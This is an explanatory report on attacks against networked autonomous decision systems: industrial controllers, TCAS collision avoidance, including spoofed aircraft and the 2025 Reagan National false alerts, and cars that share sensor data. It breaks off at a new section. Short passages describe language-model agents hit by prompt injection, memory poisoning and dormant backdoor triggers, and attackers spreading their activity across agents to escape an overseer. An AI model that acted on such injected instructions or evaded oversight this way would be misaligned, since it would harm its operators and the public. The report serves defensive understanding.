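# Security of networked autonomous systems that make real-time, high-stakes decisions

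## How networked decision agents work and where they can be attacked

A decision agent is a machine or program that takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out, or orders it carried out, without waiting for a person's approval. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance unit orders the pilots to climb or descend. Other examples include driverless cars, relays that disconnect a generator when the voltage runs too high, programs that trade shares, and software agents built on large language models. Most act within seconds and depend on data from other machines. Securing them means keeping their actions safe when an attacker tries to corrupt the data they take in, how they choose, or the orders they send.

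Automatic control is much older than computers. The steam governor, which regulates an engine's speed, dates from 1788, and anyone who wanted to interfere with it had to stand next to the engine. Networks gradually removed that protection. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021), a chapter of a British reference work on computer security, traces the change through the protocols that carry readings and commands. Modicon released one of these protocols, Modbus, in 1979 for serial cables. By the early 2000s, engineers had adapted it and its successors to run on the kind of network the internet uses. Industrial equipment typically stays in service for at least 25 years, so some devices designed for a trusted environment now operate where that trust is no longer justified.

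Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses a broad definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That definition covers fire-control systems and building door locks as well as industrial controllers. It doesn't cover a trading program, though one runs through the same cycle as a pump controller.

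### The loop

In that cycle, an agent senses, exchanges data with others, decides and acts. In a water plant, sensors send pressure and flow readings over a network to a controller. The controller compares the readings with the desired state and sends commands to actuators, the valves and motors that make physical changes. The sensors then send new readings, and the cycle repeats. A supervisory computer can change the controller's settings.

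A language-model agent has the same structure, but its inputs are web pages, emails and database entries instead of sensor readings, and its actuators are tools, meaning other programs that it can call. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, and finds distinct weaknesses in each. For example, a false item stored in memory can affect a decision weeks later.

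Three terms help describe where such a loop can be attacked, and an apartment building with an electric gate illustrates all three. The gate opens when its receiver picks up the right radio code, and the residents want to protect the bicycles in the yard.

- A **threat model** is a written account of what one wants to protect, from whom, what that attacker can do, and by what route. Here it might name a thief who can stand in the street with a radio recorder, and leave out a burglar with a cutting torch. NIST's *threat modeling* entry, in the institute's glossary, classes the exercise as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.
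- The **attack surface** is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it, as NIST's *attack surface* entry defines it. The gate has a radio receiver, a keypad, a motor cable on the outside wall and an online account through which the landlord changes the codes.
- A **trust boundary** is a point where data or commands pass from a party one does not control to a system that acts on them. The radio receiver is such a point, because anyone in the street can transmit and the motor obeys whatever the receiver accepts.

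### Attacks at each step

An attacker can make a sensor give false readings without breaking into the system. Cardenas describes attacks that alter a sensor's physical surroundings, such as using sound from a loudspeaker to disturb a drone's gyroscope. The drone's software then works as designed, but on a wrong reading. An attacker who has taken over the sensor, or holds its cryptographic keys, can send false readings directly.

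In the exchange step, an attacker can forge, delay or block messages. The first publicly reported attack on a supervisory control system used forged messages. In 2000 a contractor in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop, commercial radios and stolen control software to impersonate a pumping station on the sewage network. Over three months the attack released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage into parks, rivers and hotel grounds. Blocking messages is cruder but can do as much damage, because a controller cut off from its sensors may keep acting on old readings.

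Anyone who can give the controller orders can attack the decision itself. Stolen credentials are enough, because a command sent with a valid password looks like any other. In December 2015, attackers cut power in Ukraine by using a remote access program on distribution companies' control-room computers. If the agent learns from data, an attacker can also corrupt its training data or the finished model. At the last step, an attacker can block commands to an actuator or make the actuator do something else. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sent wrong speeds to the motors of uranium centrifuges in Iran and altered the data the controller sent back, so the operators saw no sign of the change.

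The controllers in these historical cases followed fixed rules. Their plants had, or could have had, alarms and emergency shutdowns, but Cardenas argues that such protections generally assume independent, non-malicious failures. Grid operators, for instance, plan for the loss of any one component by assuming that the protective relays will react as configured, but an attacker can change the configuration before a failure occurs. The Triton malware, found in the Middle East in 2017, targeted the safety system of an industrial plant.

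### Time to harm and time to intervene

One safeguard is to have a person approve each action or step in when something looks wrong. Let *H* be the time from a bad input to harm, and let *P* be the time a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect. A person can be the main defence only if *P* is shorter than *H*. The same limit applies to advance approval when the action is urgent. For example, a car that waited three seconds for permission to make an emergency stop would hit the obstacle.

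Nuclear engineers have worked with this comparison for decades. *Item B-17*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified as an issue in 1978, concerned a time criterion for operators' safety actions and when automatic equipment must take over. The industry standard ANS-58.8 sets requirements for deciding which actions an operator may perform and which need an automatic system or a redesign, according to its scope as reproduced by GlobalSpec.

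Researchers have measured *P* for cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Data from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car designed around the average gives many people too little time. Very early requests don't solve this, because drivers may treat them as false alarms.

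*H* can be much shorter. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lane warned the driver 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left it. Even the shortest average in Liang and colleagues' review is longer than that. A driver who was already watching the road might have reacted before the warning, but the warning alone came too late to be a defence. Both cars had reached the limits of what their steering could handle, without any attack.

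The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was also an accident. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation near Granada dropped out at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 928 more a second later, as rising voltage triggered one automatic disconnection after another. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss. Spanish operators had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

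Faster automation would not necessarily have been enough, because a fast response helps only if it suits the failure. Automatic systems did respond by cutting off customers, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. Many of the generators' protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. People had more time to act before the cascade began. The first significant voltage swings appeared at 10:30, and connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32. In a system this fast, people have to do most of their work beforehand, when they choose settings and reserves.

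A long *H* does not guarantee that a person will intervene either. Cardenas describes attacks that slowly push a system towards danger by adding errors too small for fault detection to flag. The person has plenty of time to act but sees no reason to. Stuxnet worked in a similar way, since the operators got their information through the compromised equipment.

CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises operators to limit AI control that has no human in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. In the fastest loops, where adding a person would not help, this amounts to advice to keep the learned component out of direct control. Another option is runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor can overrule a complex controller.

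Speed also leaves less time for machines to check inputs. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier make this point in their essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), named after the observe, orient, decide, act cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. They argue that an AI agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. This is a claim about today's language models, not a theorem, and it allows for a component that is fast and secure because it does very little. Runtime assurance relies on a monitor of this kind.

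### What connection adds

An attacker can broadcast a forged reading to every vehicle at a junction, or post it on a page that thousands of agents read, with almost no more effort than sending it to one controller. The forgery misleads every recipient that accepts it.

Connected agents also tend to resemble one another, which exposes them to common-cause failure. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) defines this as the failure of multiple, usually identical, systems for a shared reason. Sources include identical copies of software and undetected dependencies between interconnected systems. A safety function may then fail when it is needed or operate when it is not. Three identical backup controllers protect against a broken wire in one of them, but not against a flaw in the program they share. Common-cause failure, also called common-mode failure, is attractive to attackers because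 an input that defeats one unit will probably defeat the fleet.

A cascading failure spreads from agent to agent when one agent's output is another's input. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, reports experiments in which a single faulty or hostile agent set off failures across a group. The damage depended on how the group was organised, and adding reviewers that could challenge a result improved recovery significantly, so connections between agents can spread corrections as well as errors. The survey also recommends authenticating messages, but this solves only part of the problem, because a digital signature shows who sent a message, and an honest agent that has accepted false data will still sign it.

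These effects make it unsafe to examine each agent separately and add up the results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that interacting agents undermine threat models that used to be reasonable, and that established approaches such as zero trust, which verifies every request regardless of its source, may limit the capability of large groups of agents too much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that attackers can spread their activity across many agents so that an overseer sees nothing unusual in any one of them. Both papers mainly survey a young field, and they make a good case that the danger exists but provide much less information about how often it occurs.

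### What learning adds

An engineer can look up the voltage above which a fixed-rule relay opens. A machine-learning system instead gets its behaviour from data "without being explicitly programmed", in CISA's wording. Its developers mainly write the training procedure. The system's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters that nobody chose one by one, so reading the code does not reveal what it will do with an unfamiliar input. Researchers are developing tools to explain such decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether these would be adequate for operational technology.

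Attackers can exploit a learned system in two ways that don't work on a fixed rule. They can search for inputs that look ordinary to a person but produce the wrong output, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misidentify an object. They can also poison the training data to plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, possibly years later. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes. Learned systems can also fail without an attacker, for instance when an industrial plant changes its process and the training data no longer describe it.

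Fixed rules share some weaknesses with learned models. An attacker who knows a relay's threshold can keep a false reading just below it, and the NRC notes that all but relatively simple digital control systems are too complex to test fully. But an engineer can usually trace a fixed rule's mistake to a line of code or a setting and correct it there, while retraining a model may remove one mistake and introduce others.

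### Five questions for any decision agent

Five questions bring out the weak points of a decision agent, whether it learns or follows fixed rules:

1. **Who can write to its inputs?** The answer includes anyone who can transmit on its radio frequency, publish on a page it reads, add to its training data or log in with a stolen password.
2. **How does it check them?** Checking the sender and checking the content are separate tasks. A second sensor or a physical limit can expose a false reading that carries a valid signature.
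3. **How fast does it act?** The figure that matters is the time to harm, set against the time that a slow or distracted person would need.
4. **How does an error spread?** It may travel in messages, through software that many units share, or through the physical system itself, as the rising voltage did in Spain.
5. **What stops it?** The answer may be a person, a monitor, or a fallback state, meaning what the system does when it no longer relies on its own decisions. A car can pull over and stop. An aircraft in flight cannot, and a power grid that shuts down to protect itself has caused the blackout it was meant to prevent.

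## Aircraft collision avoidance and false aircraft sent by radio

Almost every airliner carries a unit that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. The current standard is TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of air traffic control, so it can catch controllers' mistakes as well as pilots'. It has prevented many collisions since the 1980s. However, it has to accept any correctly addressed message, whoever sent it. Security researchers suspected for years that an attacker could use this to create a false aircraft. In 2024 a team did so with certified equipment, and in March 2025 pilots landing in Washington received instructions to avoid aircraft that were not there.

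### How TCAS II works

TCAS depends on transponders, which are radios that answer queries automatically. In the modern format, Mode S, each transponder regularly broadcasts a unique address. A TCAS unit listens for these addresses and then queries each nearby aircraft. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The unit roughly estimates direction from the angle at which the reply arrives, and calculates distance from how long the reply takes.

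Every Mode S transponder waits 128 microseconds (µs) between receiving a query and replying. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, give the resulting formula:

*R* = (*c*/2)(Δ*T* − 128 µs)

Here *R* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light and Δ*T* is the time from sending the query to receiving the reply. If the reply arrives after 148 µs, subtracting the fixed wait leaves 20 µs of travel. A radio wave covers about 6 km in that time, there and back, so the other aircraft is about 3 km away. Each microsecond of timing error changes the result by about 150 metres.

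TCAS II issues alerts according to fixed rules. It estimates the seconds remaining until the two aircraft are closest and compares that time with thresholds that depend on altitude. The first alert, a traffic advisory, warns the crew but gives no order. If the danger grows, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "Climb" or "Descend". Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the thresholds are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 for a resolution advisory. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, they are 25 and 15 seconds, and below about 1,000 feet the unit gives no resolution advisories. Other rules cover aircraft that are already very close but approaching slowly.

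When both aircraft have TCAS, each unit selects a direction and sends the other a message not to select a conflicting one. If the two directions still conflict, the unit with the higher address reverses its selection. If the other aircraft has no TCAS, the unit selects a direction without coordinating.

Pilots must obey a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. The International Civil Aviation Organization expects them to respond to the first advisory within five seconds. *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) traces this rule to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed the controller's instruction to descend. The other crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would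 have missed each other.

The rule makes sense when a collision may be 15 seconds away, but it means that nobody checks whether the threat is real. Controllers must let the manoeuvre continue until the pilots report that they are clear. Some modern airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically.

### The successor, ACAS X

Over the years, engineers added so many rules to TCAS that it became difficult to adapt. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses tables that a computer has optimised. Its designers assign a penalty to each outcome, with a far larger penalty for a collision than for an unnecessary alert. The computer uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a series of decisions by working backwards from the last one, to calculate the expected penalty of each possible order in each situation. In flight, the unit looks up its situation in the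 tables and uses the expected penalties to decide whether to sound an alert and what to order.

ACAS X doesn't learn in flight, and its tables are part of a published standard. However, like learned systems, it can be hard to predict, because nobody wrote the individual table entries. Smith and colleagues found ACAS X's response at a given time to closest approach harder to predict than TCAS's, and ran simulations to determine it.

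The main argument for upgrading to ACAS X is safety. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but issued no resolution advisory because of its altitude limits, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. The recommendations the NTSB (2026) sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2026 include moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the pilots' union ALPA. Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

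### False aircraft in the laboratory

An attacker can easily lie about altitude, because TCAS uses whatever figure the reply contains. Distance is much harder to fake, because TCAS calculates it from the reply's timing. An attacker on the ground is usually farther from the target than the false aircraft should appear to be, so the replies have to leave sooner than a genuine transponder would send them. The attacker must repeatedly receive a query, compose an answer and transmit it in less than 128 µs, with timing accurate to a few hundred nanoseconds.

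Earlier attempts failed at this step. Timothy Graziano of Virginia Tech tested a working TCAS unit, and his shortest delay was about 606 milliseconds, thousands of times too long. Longo and colleagues write that this corresponds to an aircraft 908 km away, but their formula gives about 91,000 km. Either distance is much too far to cause an alert. Other researchers avoided the problem by attacking simulations that did not check the timing.

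Longo and colleagues overcame it with software they wrote for speed, running on commercial equipment that costs about $10,000. Their target was a Garmin TCAS unit with its transponder, control panel and cockpit display, all certified for use in aircraft. A simulator supplied altitude and speed data so the unit behaved as if in flight. The antennas sat in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio signals from escaping, and a camera recorded the display.

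The attacker's system could reply reliably after 100 µs, 28 µs sooner than a real transponder. Each microsecond changes the displayed distance by 150 metres, so an attacker up to 4.2 km away can make a false aircraft appear at zero distance. Even with an instant reply, the attacker would have to be within about 19 km to do this. In 200 trials with a false aircraft placed very close, traffic advisories appeared within 10 seconds and resolution advisories within 20. In another test, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles away, and its displayed distance had a median error of about 125 metres.

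The researchers estimate that an attacker would have roughly an 80% chance of causing a resolution advisory. They calculated this from the laboratory timings and the 16 seconds that an aircraft at a typical cruising speed takes to cover 4.2 km, and did not measure it on aircraft in flight. Airliners usually cruise at an altitude of about 10 km, out of reach of such a transmitter on the ground. The realistic targets are aircraft near airports, which fly lower and more slowly and would stay in range longer.

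An attacker in a fixed position can't choose the direction from which the false aircraft seems to come. This offers little protection, because TCAS II orders only vertical manoeuvres. A false aircraft slightly above a real aircraft in level flight can cause an order to descend, and one below can cause an order to climb. The attacker can also use the false aircraft to take part in the negotiation and influence which order the real crew receives.

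A second attack turns off resolution advisories. Ground stations can send TCAS a command to reduce its sensitivity, a feature meant to prevent unnecessary resolution advisories where aircraft routinely fly close together, such as on parallel approaches. The unit doesn't check that the command comes from a genuine ground station. In the tests, every forged command took effect immediately and left only traffic advisories available. The cockpit display showed the change, but a crew would have to notice it. The setting expires after 240 seconds unless the attacker renews it. The attack doesn't require precise timing, and one attacker could use it against many aircraft at once.

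Both attacks would be harder outdoors. The Faraday cage contained no other transmitters, whereas the air around a busy airport is full of transponder signals. An attacker would also have to know the target's precise position to control which order it received. Smith and colleagues estimate that the attack would need a transmitter of up to 500 watts and an antenna that can follow the aircraft, and they doubt that suitable equipment is available off the shelf.

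The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted accepted the findings but saw no need to act, because the flaws affect every unit that follows the standard. This is a common-mode failure in the specification, so an airline can't avoid it by buying from a different supplier.

### The official warning

CISA (2025) released an advisory about both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. It explains that operators can upgrade to ACAS X, or to a transponder that meets the newer DO-181F standard, to fix the flaw that lets attackers turn off resolution advisories. The attack doesn't work on ACAS X because that system doesn't use the sensitivity setting in its calculations, which Longo and colleagues describe as an unintended benefit. CISA listed no mitigation for false aircraft.

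CISA added that both attacks require very specific conditions and were unlikely outside a laboratory. This was reasonable for false aircraft, given the timing problem, but is less convincing for the attack that turns advisories off. CISA described both flaws as highly complex to exploit, yet its own severity score for the flaw behind this attack rates the complexity as low. It also wrote that attackers could not exploit the flaws "remotely", but this is reassuring only about attacks over the internet, and an attacker within radio range doesn't need the internet.

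### The alerts near Reagan National Airport

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport began to report alerts for traffic that nobody could see. The alerts continued from 11:09 to 14:10 UTC (6:09 to 9:10 a.m. local time). One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

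*Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, reconstructs the morning from recorded radio calls and 110 messages that the aircraft broadcast automatically during resolution advisories. It counts ten affected aircraft, eight that received resolution advisories and two that received only traffic advisories. Three crews abandoned their landings. Some crews were only about 1,200 feet up when TCAS ordered them to descend.

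Other counts differ. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of at least a dozen flights. A congressional letter that draws on an FAA briefing gives ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds for "the first week of March", and includes Coast Guard aircraft. Longo and colleagues used public recordings from one morning and list only airline flights. These differences may explain the gap, but nobody has published a list that would settle the question.

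Cruz gave the first detailed explanation at a hearing on 27 March. He said the Secret Service and the Navy had tested counter-drone equipment in the same frequency band as TCAS, despite an earlier FAA warning. Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed this account. Cruz was highly critical but said the agencies had triggered the alerts "inadvertently", according to Fortune (2025).

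On 14 April, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two House committees, gave more detail in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). They wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring ones. According to the letter, the Secret Service operated it outside those limits and did not tell the FAA it was switching it on. This is the most specific official explanation available, but Larsen and Thompson were relaying a briefing, and the FAA has not published the analysis.

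The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on 1 March. Taken literally, the statement doesn't contradict the FAA's finding, because the Secret Service could have switched the equipment on in response to a suspected drone. Larsen and Thompson asked about this possibility in their letter, and there appears to be no public answer.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues argue that the events are evidence of a cyberattack. They reach this conclusion by ruling out alternatives:

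- Equipment failure is unlikely, because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all showed the same fault over three hours.
- A real aircraft should have been visible. The weather was clear enough for visual approaches, and the reported threat was usually only a few hundred metres away. No crew saw it, and controllers had nothing on radar.
- A stationary transmitter that replied at the normal time would have produced distances consistent with one fixed point. The researchers drew a circle around each aircraft at the reported distance, and the circles did not meet.

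The remaining possibility is a transmitter on the ground that made itself seem closer than it was. The false aircraft used Mode C, an older format in which replies contain an altitude but no address. To show that such an attack is possible, the researchers built a Mode C transmitter around a chip that costs about $25,000. The transmitter appeared about 1.9 km closer than it was, and its replies passed every check on a certified avionics tester except the one for power, which was too low. The researchers did not repeat the 2024 test against a real TCAS unit.

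The evidence for a ground transmitter is good, but it gives little indication of who operated the transmitter or why. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that a counter-drone system could, in principle, create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. They also note that a foreign state could place a transmitter near a government site to cast suspicion on the government. There is no direct evidence for this second possibility, whereas the FAA reportedly identified specific equipment and an operator.

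The official explanation is also incomplete. Noise leaking from the equipment into the TCAS band would not easily explain why the false aircraft reported the same altitude, 2,300 feet, in 106 of the 110 messages. If the equipment was the source, it must have sent signals that TCAS could read as a series of valid replies, either by design or through a fault that no agency has described. On the available evidence, government counter-drone equipment is the most likely source, and a deliberate attack by an outsider is possible but unproven.

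When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published an explanation, and no later finding seems to be public. The Department of Homeland Security told congressional staff that it had opened an internal investigation, but its results have not appeared. The NTSB's 2026 report concerns the January collision. Longo and colleagues also wrote that CISA was updating its advisory to reflect their work, but a stored copy of the advisory's record, CISA's *ICSA-25-021-01* (2024, a misprint for 2025), shows no revision.

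### Finding the transmitter

During a resolution advisory, an aircraft broadcasts details of the threat. If the threat uses Mode C, the broadcast includes the threat's altitude, distance and direction. Longo, Ratto and colleagues realised that aircraft under attack therefore transmit clues to the attacker's position, which anyone with a suitable receiver can collect.

The clues to the attacker's position are poor because the distance is false and the direction may be wrong by 27 degrees or more. About a third of the directions in the Reagan data were so far off that the researchers treated them as outliers, which their method discards first. The method then scatters 1,000 guesses across the map and scores each one against every message. A guess scores well if it lies in roughly the reported direction and its distance is plausible after allowing for an attacker who is farther away than claimed.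 The program gradually replaces poor guesses with new ones near the good guesses, until they gather around the most likely position. This technique, called a particle filter, takes about seven seconds per run.

In simulations of the attack type that best matches the Reagan events, the median error was 855 metres. It was 332 metres for attackers who faked their distance less aggressively and 1,205 metres for those who faked it more aggressively. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter. When the simulated transmitter moved, the area of uncertainty grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres, which would at least alert an investigator that something was wrong.

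For the Reagan events, the estimated transmitter position was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the prohibited airspace around the Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. This fits the FAA's reported finding, since the observatory is a Navy site and the Secret Service protects the vice president. But nobody has published the transmitter's true position, so the result can't confirm that the method is accurate.

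Within 40 minutes of the first alert, when only two aircraft had received one, the method could have narrowed the search to an area of 4.3 square kilometres with a one-in-three chance of containing the transmitter. By the same formula, an area with a 95% chance would cover about 32 square kilometres. That might still help investigators end a three-hour attack, but it can't help the first crews, who have five seconds to respond.

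An attacker could also avoid the method by using Mode S for the false aircraft, as in the 2024 experiments, because the broadcast then gives the threat's address but not its distance or direction. Longo and colleagues propose adding a message that would include the distance and direction of every threat, and cover traffic advisories too. Until that message is added, controllers would have to ask pilots to read the figures from their displays.

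### What better decision logic cannot fix

Smith and colleagues tested whether the more sophisticated logic of ACAS X would resist false aircraft. They ran the official code on 6,000 real flight paths recorded around six airports in Europe and the United States. Their simulated attacker was on the ground under the flight path and could report any altitude but could not fake its distance. The attacker caused a resolution advisory on 44% of all flights, and on 79% of flights that stayed between 2,350 and 13,306 feet, where the geometry favours an attacker on the ground. On average, a successful attack moved the aircraft 590 feet from its original altitude.

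These figures don't predict how well a real attack would work, because the program tried many strategies for each flight and kept the best, which a real attacker could not do. It also assumed that the radio link worked perfectly. However, a real attacker might be able to fake distance as well. The researchers did not run the same attacks on TCAS II, so the results don't show which system is more vulnerable.

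A single false aircraft could start a cascade of alerts. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in stacks, usually 1,000 feet apart, and one that suddenly moves 590 feet may set off genuine alerts in its neighbours. False alerts can also do lasting damage to pilots' trust in the system. In an earlier simulator study with 30 pilots, crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to set it to give only traffic advisories or switch it to standby. An attacker who causes enough false alarms may therefore get pilots to turn off the protection themselves.

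Better logic alone can't solve this, because a set of rules or a table always gives the same output for the same inputs. If a false aircraft produces the same replies as a real one on a collision course, the system must order a manoeuvre for both or for neither. Designers could raise the threshold for ordering a manoeuvre, but the system would then miss real threats, and a missed threat is worse than a false alarm.

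ACAS X could make attacks easier in one respect. Its designers want it to use more data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, obtained from satellite navigation, and one planned version would rely on these broadcasts alone. A broadcast doesn't verify the position it reports. Measuring the round trip of a signal provides a physical check, which kept attackers out of TCAS for years. Longo and colleagues urge authorities not to rely on self-reported data alone until stronger security is in place.

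Information that the attacker can't easily fake would help. An aircraft could measure the vertical angle at which a reply arrives. If the reply gives a higher altitude but the signal comes from below, something is wrong, so an attacker who wanted to force a descent would need an antenna above the target. The aircraft could also measure the Doppler effect, the slight change in frequency that shows how fast a transmitter is approaching. Longo and colleagues consider these the most practical defences because each airline could add them to its own aircraft without waiting for others.

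Cryptographic signatures would be stronger in principle, but they require new equipment on every aircraft. During the changeover, TCAS would still have to respond to aircraft without signatures, so an attacker could imitate one of those. The false aircraft near Reagan already appeared to be of the oldest type that TCAS recognises.

Safety and security may also conflict over how close to the ground the system should operate. A House bill would have the FAA study whether ACAS X could issue advisories at lower altitudes, though the NTSB says this doesn't fully implement what it recommended. Lower limits might prevent another collision like the one in January 2025, but they would also allow a false aircraft to trigger advisories nearer the ground, where crews have the least room to recover from an unnecessary manoeuvre.

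## Cars that share sensor data and the false objects an attacker can add

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. For example, a car behind a parked lorry can learn about a cyclist on the far side from an oncoming car. The receiving car then steers and brakes partly based on data from strangers' cars. As with TCAS, an attacker can send false data that makes the car detect objects that don't exist. False data can also hide real objects or change where they appear to be. Unlike TCAS, these systems detect objects with neural networks trained on examples.

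### What cars can share

Most research on the subject uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, typically ten times a second. Each scan, or frame, produces a cloud of points. A neural network turns the points into a feature map, a grid of numbers describing each patch of ground. It then turns the feature map into a list of objects with their positions and sizes. Cars can share the raw points (early fusion), the feature map (intermediate fusion) or the object list (late fusion).

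*CoSDH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how much data each option needs. The figures below are for simulated traffic, in megabits per second (Mbps) per sending car.

| What the car sends | Data rate | What a dishonest car can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 83 Mbps | Add or hide objects, but the false points must look like a real laser scan |
| Feature map | 2,640 Mbps, or about 2 to 5 Mbps compressed | Add, hide or shift objects with numbers that have no obvious physical meaning |
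| Object list | 0.2 Mbps | Add or shift objects easily, but rarely hide one that an honest car reports |

A common type of car radio carries about 27 Mbps in total, which leaves 6.75 Mbps each for four partners. Raw points don't fit, and feature maps fit only after compression. Estimates of the amount of data vary with the sensors and the number of objects. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) puts raw data at up to gigabits per second and object lists at several kilobits. In the paper's own method, cars with vision-language models, which process both images and text, exchange messages about blind spots. The paper estimates that this takes even less data than object lists, assuming one message every 100 seconds.

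Sharing can greatly improve detection. In Xu and colleagues' simulated traffic, a car scored 67% on a strict accuracy measure when working alone, 87% with shared object lists and 89% with shared raw points. Their own method, which combines compressed feature maps with object lists, scored 93%. But sharing can also make detection worse, even when the data is honest. On recordings of real traffic, simply merging object lists reduced the score from 55% to 50% because the lists contained many poor detections.

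According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), cars that share feature maps normally must all use the same network to produce them, and accuracy drops sharply otherwise. Using the same network also helps attackers, who can search the copy in their own car for a flaw that would cause a common-mode failure.

### What cars on the road share today

Cars on sale today mostly share safety messages, which are much simpler than sensor data. A Toyota engineer told a congress in April 2026 that about 2.5 million vehicles on European roads can exchange these messages and that there are around 3,000 roadside units, according to Traffic Technology Today. Centro's *How two million Volkswagens 'see' hazards before we do* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has built about two million cars with this ability. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports that about 4% of vehicles in China had a comparable system in 2025, despite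 full coverage in 20 cities and more than 11,000 roadside units. TechInsights expects the share to reach about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements.

These cars mainly exchange hazard warnings, such as a queue ahead, emergency braking or an approaching ambulance. Most warnings are for the driver, but some cars also act on them. eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* says adaptive cruise control can, in certain configurations, slow a car before a traffic jam comes into view. Full collaborative perception is still mostly in research and trials. The attacks below therefore target research systems, although a false queue warning could already slow some cars on the road.

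### What a signature proves

Vehicle networks use digital signatures to reject messages from outsiders. The sending car computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses a certificate from a trusted authority to check the code. A valid signature shows that someone with the key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show that the message is true. An attacker who controls a car with a valid key can change the data before the car signs it.

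Signatures would still stop an attacker who has only a radio, which was all that the attack on TCAS required. They also link false messages to a certificate, which an authority can withdraw. The industry association 5GAA describes how this works in its *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022). Each car checks incoming messages for anomalies and may report them to a central misbehaviour authority. 5GAA counts sending incorrect data as misbehaviour, whether deliberate or accidental. The European standards body ETSI issued a new version of its reporting standard, *Misbehaviour Reporting service*, in January 2026.

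Reporting mainly protects cars targeted later, since the first car to receive a false object may have only a second or two to respond. Manufacturers have also agreed on rules for when a car should send a warning. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group, calls these rules "triggering conditions" and argues that trust depends on reliable content as well as security. The rules make warnings from uncompromised cars more consistent, but an attacker can ignore them.

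### Adding and removing cars

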